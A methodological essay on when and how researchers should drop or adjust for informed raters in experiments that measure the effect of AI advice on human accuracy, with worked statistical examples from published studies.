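Luck explains little of the 84% score. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves such a score by about four points, and this person scored 27 points higher than the others. But a sample of five is too small to show how common such people are. If they gain nothing from the AI, the average benefit is 14.6 points when they make up 20% of the population and 17.3 points when they make up 5%.

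### Statistical power

Researchers may also drop raters to gain statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. *To be or not to be in the sample?*, a paper on accounting experiments, describes a similar disagreement about whether to drop participants who fail a check on whether they took in the treatment. Some researchers recommend dropping them to increase power, while others warn that this endangers the randomisation.

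Dropping informed raters raises power if the AI doesn't change their answers, and can lower power if it does. Suppose half of the raters receive wrong advice and half receive none, and each answers one question with two options. As before, 40% know the answer, and wrong advice lowers accuracy among the rest from 50% to 25%. The table shows how many people a researcher has to recruit for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy.

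| Analysis | AI never misleads informed raters | AI misleads a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, simple comparison | 319 | 115 |
| Uninformed raters only | 183 | 183 |
| Everyone, adjusted for prior knowledge | 183 | 85 |

If informed raters, who make up 40% of the sample, never change their answers, including them dilutes the effect from 25 points to 15. Dropping them cuts the number of recruits the study needs from 319 to 183, of whom the researcher analyses 110. If the AI instead misleads a quarter of the informed raters, the effect is 25 points among both informed and uninformed raters, and dropping the informed ones only discards evidence.

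For the adjusted analysis, the researcher calculates the effect separately for informed and uninformed raters, then combines the results using the formula for the average effect. If informed raters are unaffected, this has the same power as dropping them, and it estimates the effect on everyone. If they are affected, it needs less than half as many recruits as dropping them does. Part of that reduction occurs because informed raters' answers vary less than guesses do. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the study would need 110 recruits instead of 85.

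These figures assume the researcher knows exactly who was informed before the advice. A real study will count some raters who guessed as informed, which reduces the gain from both dropping informed raters and adjusting for prior knowledge. A researcher also can't know in advance which column of the table applies, because the evidence on whether knowledge protects people is mixed.

### Exclusion before and after assignment

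If a researcher drops people before random assignment, chance still decides which of the remaining raters get the AI. The comparison between groups stays valid, but it applies to a narrower set of people. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) make this point about attention checks given before the treatment in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*.

A researcher can drop raters even during the final analysis without biasing the comparison, as long as the decision depends only on answers recorded before the raters received the advice. The decision should also follow a rule fixed in advance.

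Dropping people because of something recorded after the advice can cause post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, express the bias in a formula, which in its simplest form is

estimate = true effect + γ × (average u in the treated group − average u in the control group).

Here u is a trait that affects the outcome, such as general knowledge, and γ is the strength of its influence. The averages cover only people who stay in the analysis. Random assignment makes the difference in brackets zero on average, but dropping people based on something the treatment changed can make it positive or negative. A larger sample doesn't fix this, and neither does controlling for the variable the researcher used to drop people, because the imbalance may be in a trait nobody measured.

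Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a survey about Allison Eid, then a judge on Colorado's supreme court. Some participants read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee for the US Supreme Court, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to Eid politically, based on where they placed her after reading about her. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 points among the others.

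Sorting people by how close they felt to Eid reversed the result because Trump's endorsement made her seem more conservative. The people who felt close to her after reading about the endorsement were therefore more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it, so the apparent gain in support came from comparing conservatives with moderates.

The practice was common in political science. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental papers published in three leading journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, the analysis dropped people or adjusted the results based on something the treatment might have changed. Nine of the papers contained evidence that the treatment had changed it.

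### Asking "Did you already know this?" at the end

Suppose 100 raters receive wrong advice from an AI and another 100 receive none. At the end, the researcher asks everyone "Did you already know this?" and drops those who say yes. In the group without advice, 40 raters knew the answer and say yes. The other 60 guessed, and half of them were right.

In the AI group, the 40 who knew the answer also say yes, but so do 20 of the 30 who followed the AI, because its answer now seems obvious to them. That leaves 10 followers, who are all wrong, and 30 guessers, of whom 15 are right. Accuracy among the remaining raters is 37.5%, so the advice appears to have lowered accuracy by 12.5 points, half its true effect on uninformed raters.

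The estimate can be even worse when equal numbers say yes in both groups. Suppose 20 of the informed raters keep their right answer but lose confidence when the AI contradicts it, and say they hadn't really known. Now 40 people in each group say yes, so comparing the counts doesn't reveal a problem.

| Raters who stay in the analysis | Right answers | Accuracy | Apparent effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
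| No AI | 30 of 60 | 50% | |
| AI, 60 people say yes | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | −12.5 points |
| AI, 40 people say yes | 35 of 60 | 58.3% | +8.3 points |

In the last row, wrong advice seems to make people more accurate because the supposedly uninformed raters in the AI group include 20 people who knew the answer.

Aronow and colleagues found a case in which two groups failed a comprehension check at similar rates, but the people who failed differed between the groups. They repeated a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino on whether Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Al Qaeda weapons laboratory. Participants read a story about how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work, then answered a question to check that they had understood it. In two versions of the story, 6.4% and 7.5% of people failed the check. Women made up 25% of those who failed in one version and 64%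 in the other, so dropping everyone who failed would have removed mostly men from one group and mostly women from the other.

A test that finds no difference in how many people the researcher dropped from each group is therefore weak reassurance. A clear difference is still a useful warning, because it means the advice affected who stayed in the analysis.

### A debate study that removed 31 people

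In the detective-story debate experiment, Liu and colleagues removed 31 of 400 participants. Two had failed a question about what happened in the story, asked after the verdict. The researchers estimated that the other 29 had read faster than 400 words a minute, the top of the normal range for silent reading. Their published plan mentioned a comprehension check and an attention check, but they added the speed limit later.

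The researchers were screening for inattention rather than prior knowledge, but the statistical risk is the same, because they measured reading speed after each person had received a debate, and the debate could have affected it. Padding, one of the rhetorical tricks, might tempt people to skim. If the groups filled as planned, the researchers removed 8 of the 80 people who read padded debates and between 4 and 6 of the 80 for each of the other tricks. They also removed 8 of the 80 who read debates with no tricks, so these differences may well be due to chance.

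We can work out from the published counts how much the removals could matter. People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a trick and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues report half of that gap, 8.6 points, as the effect. They had planned for 160 people in each group and analysed 148 and 149.

| Assumption about the 23 people removed from these groups | First speaker used a trick | Second speaker used a trick | Effect of the trick |
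|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99 of 148 (66.9%) | 74 of 149 (49.7%) | 8.6 points |
| All voted against the side with the trick | 99 of 160 (61.9%) | 85 of 160 (53.1%) | 4.4 points |
| All voted for the side with the trick | 111 of 160 (69.4%) | 74 of 160 (46.3%) | 11.6 points |

The removals therefore can't have reversed the direction of the effect. Under the least favourable assumption, that all 23 people voted the same way, the effect would no longer be statistically significant, but this is very unlikely.

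Another comparison in the paper is less secure, because judges said which side seemed more biased only after giving their verdict. Of the 88 who correctly named the side with the trick, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may have led people to discount the argument. But the verdict may instead have shaped the answer about bias, since people who have just voted against a side have a reason to call it biased.

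### Improving without any help

Some researchers keep only raters whose initial answer was wrong, to see how often the AI corrects them. Because they record that answer before showing the AI's advice, selecting by it doesn't bias a comparison between randomised groups. But comparing each rater's second answer with their first can overstate the AI's effect, because people chosen for a wrong answer tend to improve on a second try without any help. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which unusually bad or good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

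Of the 100 invented raters, 30 guess wrong on the first try. If everyone answers again without the AI, half of these 30 will guess right, so their accuracy will rise from 0% to 50%. Half of the 30 who guessed right the first time will now guess wrong, so accuracy for the whole group will stay at 70%. A researcher looking only at the raters who started out wrong would see a 50-point improvement even though nobody had learned anything.

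Real raters often remember their first answer and repeat it. On a question with two options, the improvement without help is

share who guess afresh × 50 points.

If a fifth of the raters guess again on a two-choice question, 10% of those who started out wrong will correct themselves without advice. If 60% end up right after correct advice from the AI, the AI's effect is therefore 50 percentage points, not 60. A researcher can find this out only from a control group that answers twice without advice and goes through the same selection.

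*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) included a control group that answered twice. In one experiment, 60 medical students answered 42 two-option questions about internal medicine. The researchers then randomly assigned half the students to discuss the questions in groups of three and the other half to answer again alone.

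| Students | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, all | 75.4% | 85.2% |
| No discussion, all | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Discussion, best performers | 80.3% | 85.3% |
| No discussion, best performers | 83.3% | 82.1% |

The best performers in the control group, who worked alone, got slightly worse, as regression to the mean predicts, although a change this small could be chance. The best performers in the discussion groups improved by 5.0 points, and comparing them with the control group suggests that discussion improved their scores by closer to 6.2 points. Luck had little effect here because each score averages 42 answers, but it matters far more when a researcher selects raters by their answer to a single question.

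### Dropping people who know too little

Sheffer and colleagues also left seven of the 60 students out of these individual results because their scores were not significantly better than chance. A student needs about 27 right answers on the 42 two-option questions (64%) to meet that standard. Bowman and colleagues dropped the people who knew most, but this exclusion removed the least informed students because the researchers wanted to remove anyone who was guessing at random.

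This also changes the estimand. The individual results apply to students who already knew a fair amount, and provide little evidence about how discussion affects those who knew almost nothing.

If the first round of answers decided who stayed, some students of borderline ability stayed because they guessed well. Their luck would make the first-round average slightly too high and the gain from discussion slightly too small. Dropping people with high unaided scores has the opposite effect and makes the gain look larger.

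Sheffer and colleagues don't specify which round counted towards the threshold. If it was the second, discussion could have lifted weak students over it and kept them in the analysis, while similar students in the control group were excluded. But the exclusions were nearly equal, with three from the discussion groups and four from the control group. The researchers also analysed the majority vote in each group of three without excluding anyone, and its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.5%, so the benefit of discussion doesn't depend on the exclusions.

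In another experiment by Sheffer and colleagues, medical students answered 50 questions about children's medicine and then chose for themselves which to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo. Their initial accuracy was 54% on the questions they discussed and 90% on those where they received no response from the AI. They mostly discussed questions they were unsure about, so the large gains after discussion apply to those questions, not to the whole test.

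This experiment had no randomised control group. Accuracy stayed at 90% on the questions without an AI response, but students were surest of those answers and had little reason to reconsider them. That result therefore can't show how many mistakes students would have corrected alone on the harder questions.

### Adjusting for knowledge and reporting both results

Researchers who know which raters were informed before the advice can adjust for prior knowledge without dropping anyone. The adjusted analysis in the table on power is a form of what *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls post-stratification. Researchers can also include a quiz score or confidence rating in a regression, so they don't have to divide raters into two groups. Montgomery and colleagues recommend such adjustments only for variables that the treatment can't have changed, preferably ones measured beforehand.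 But asking raters beforehand risks priming them, a problem that Blackwell and colleagues analysed.

Researchers can also report the results with and without the informed raters. If they add p and the effects on informed and uninformed raters, a reader can calculate the average effect for any mix of the two. The restricted result alone doesn't show how much the exclusion changes the estimate. For the same reason, Aronow and colleagues recommend focusing on the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to the other.

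In the researchers' repeat of the nuclear survey, approval of a nuclear strike rose steadily as conventional weapons became less effective, but only when people who failed the check were excluded. With everyone included, approval was about the same whether conventional weapons worked 70% or 45% of the time. Some people had read the smaller disadvantage, at 70%, as a large one and responded accordingly. The researchers counted this as a misunderstanding, but it was part of how the story affected its readers.

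If the treatment affected which raters were excluded, also reporting the full-sample result doesn't correct the restricted one. In the example where wrong advice seems to raise accuracy by 8 points, the full sample correctly shows a 15-point fall, but the restricted result is still misleading about uninformed raters.

### Bounds for dropped raters

When researchers have already dropped people based on a check that the treatment could affect, they can calculate the range of effects that fit the data. If they know how many people they dropped from each group, they can bound the effect for everyone by filling in the missing answers with the most extreme values, as in the table for the debate study.

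Aronow and colleagues derived bounds for people who would have passed the check in either group. With two groups, the researcher trims a share of the remaining raters from each one, equal to

share who failed in the other group ÷ share who passed in this group.

The researcher trims right answers to find the lowest possible accuracy and wrong answers to find the highest. Suppose that 10% of raters fail in each group, and that among those who pass, 60% are right with the AI and 50% without it. The share to trim is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%. Among people who would always pass, accuracy then lies between 55% and 67.5% with the AI and between 44% and 56% without it. The apparent effect is 10 percentage points, but the true effect on these people could be from −1 to +24 points.

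If the researcher drops 40% of each group instead, the share to trim is 67%, and the bounds run from −100 to +100. Bounds can therefore be useful when a study loses a few inattentive people, but not when it drops many supposedly informed ones. Even in the nuclear survey, the ranges for the different versions of the story overlapped.

### Modelling ability and difficulty

Researchers can avoid sorting raters into informed and uninformed by estimating how likely each person is to answer each question correctly. Psychologists who design tests do this with item response models. A simple version for a study of AI advice is

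probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty + effect of the AI)).

Without the AI, a rater whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. The model allows for partial knowledge and can compare raters who answered different questions. But it needs many answers per rater and per question, including some from people working without the AI.

The model also assumes that some raters are easier to mislead than others. If wrong advice has an effect of −1, a rater with a 50% chance of being right falls to 27%, while a rater with a 95% chance falls only to 87.5%. The shape of the formula makes knowledge appear to protect people. To test whether it really does, a researcher has to let the AI's effect vary with ability, and should check the result against the raw percentages.

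An ability score can't identify a rater who happens to know a specific fact. On questions with two options, the model also needs a minimum probability of a correct answer near 50% to allow for lucky guesses.

### Reweighting to a stated population

A study's sample may contain a much smaller share of informed people than the workplace where people will use the AI. Researchers can then reweight the results, counting informed raters more heavily so that the sample matches the workplace.

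Suppose 20% of the raters in a study of 400 people know the answers, compared with 70% of the nurses who will use the AI. Suppose also that wrong advice lowers accuracy by 5 points among informed raters and by 25 points among the rest.

| | Informed raters | Uninformed raters | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the study | 20% | 80% | −21 points |
| Share of the nurses | 70% | 30% | −11 points |
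| Weight for each rater | 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 | 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 | |

The study's unweighted average is nearly twice the expected harm among the nurses. Reweighting corrects this, but the result then depends heavily on only 80 informed raters. With these weights, the 400 raters give an estimate about as precise as 156 equally weighted raters would.

The calculation assumes that informed participants react to the AI as informed nurses would. Weighting on several characteristics at once can make this assumption more plausible. Aronow and colleagues recruited participants online for their nuclear survey and weighted them to match the original sample on education, income, party, religion and other traits.

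Reweighting also requires some informed raters. If the researcher has dropped them all, no weight can make them 70% of the sample, and the researcher has to guess their effect in the formula.
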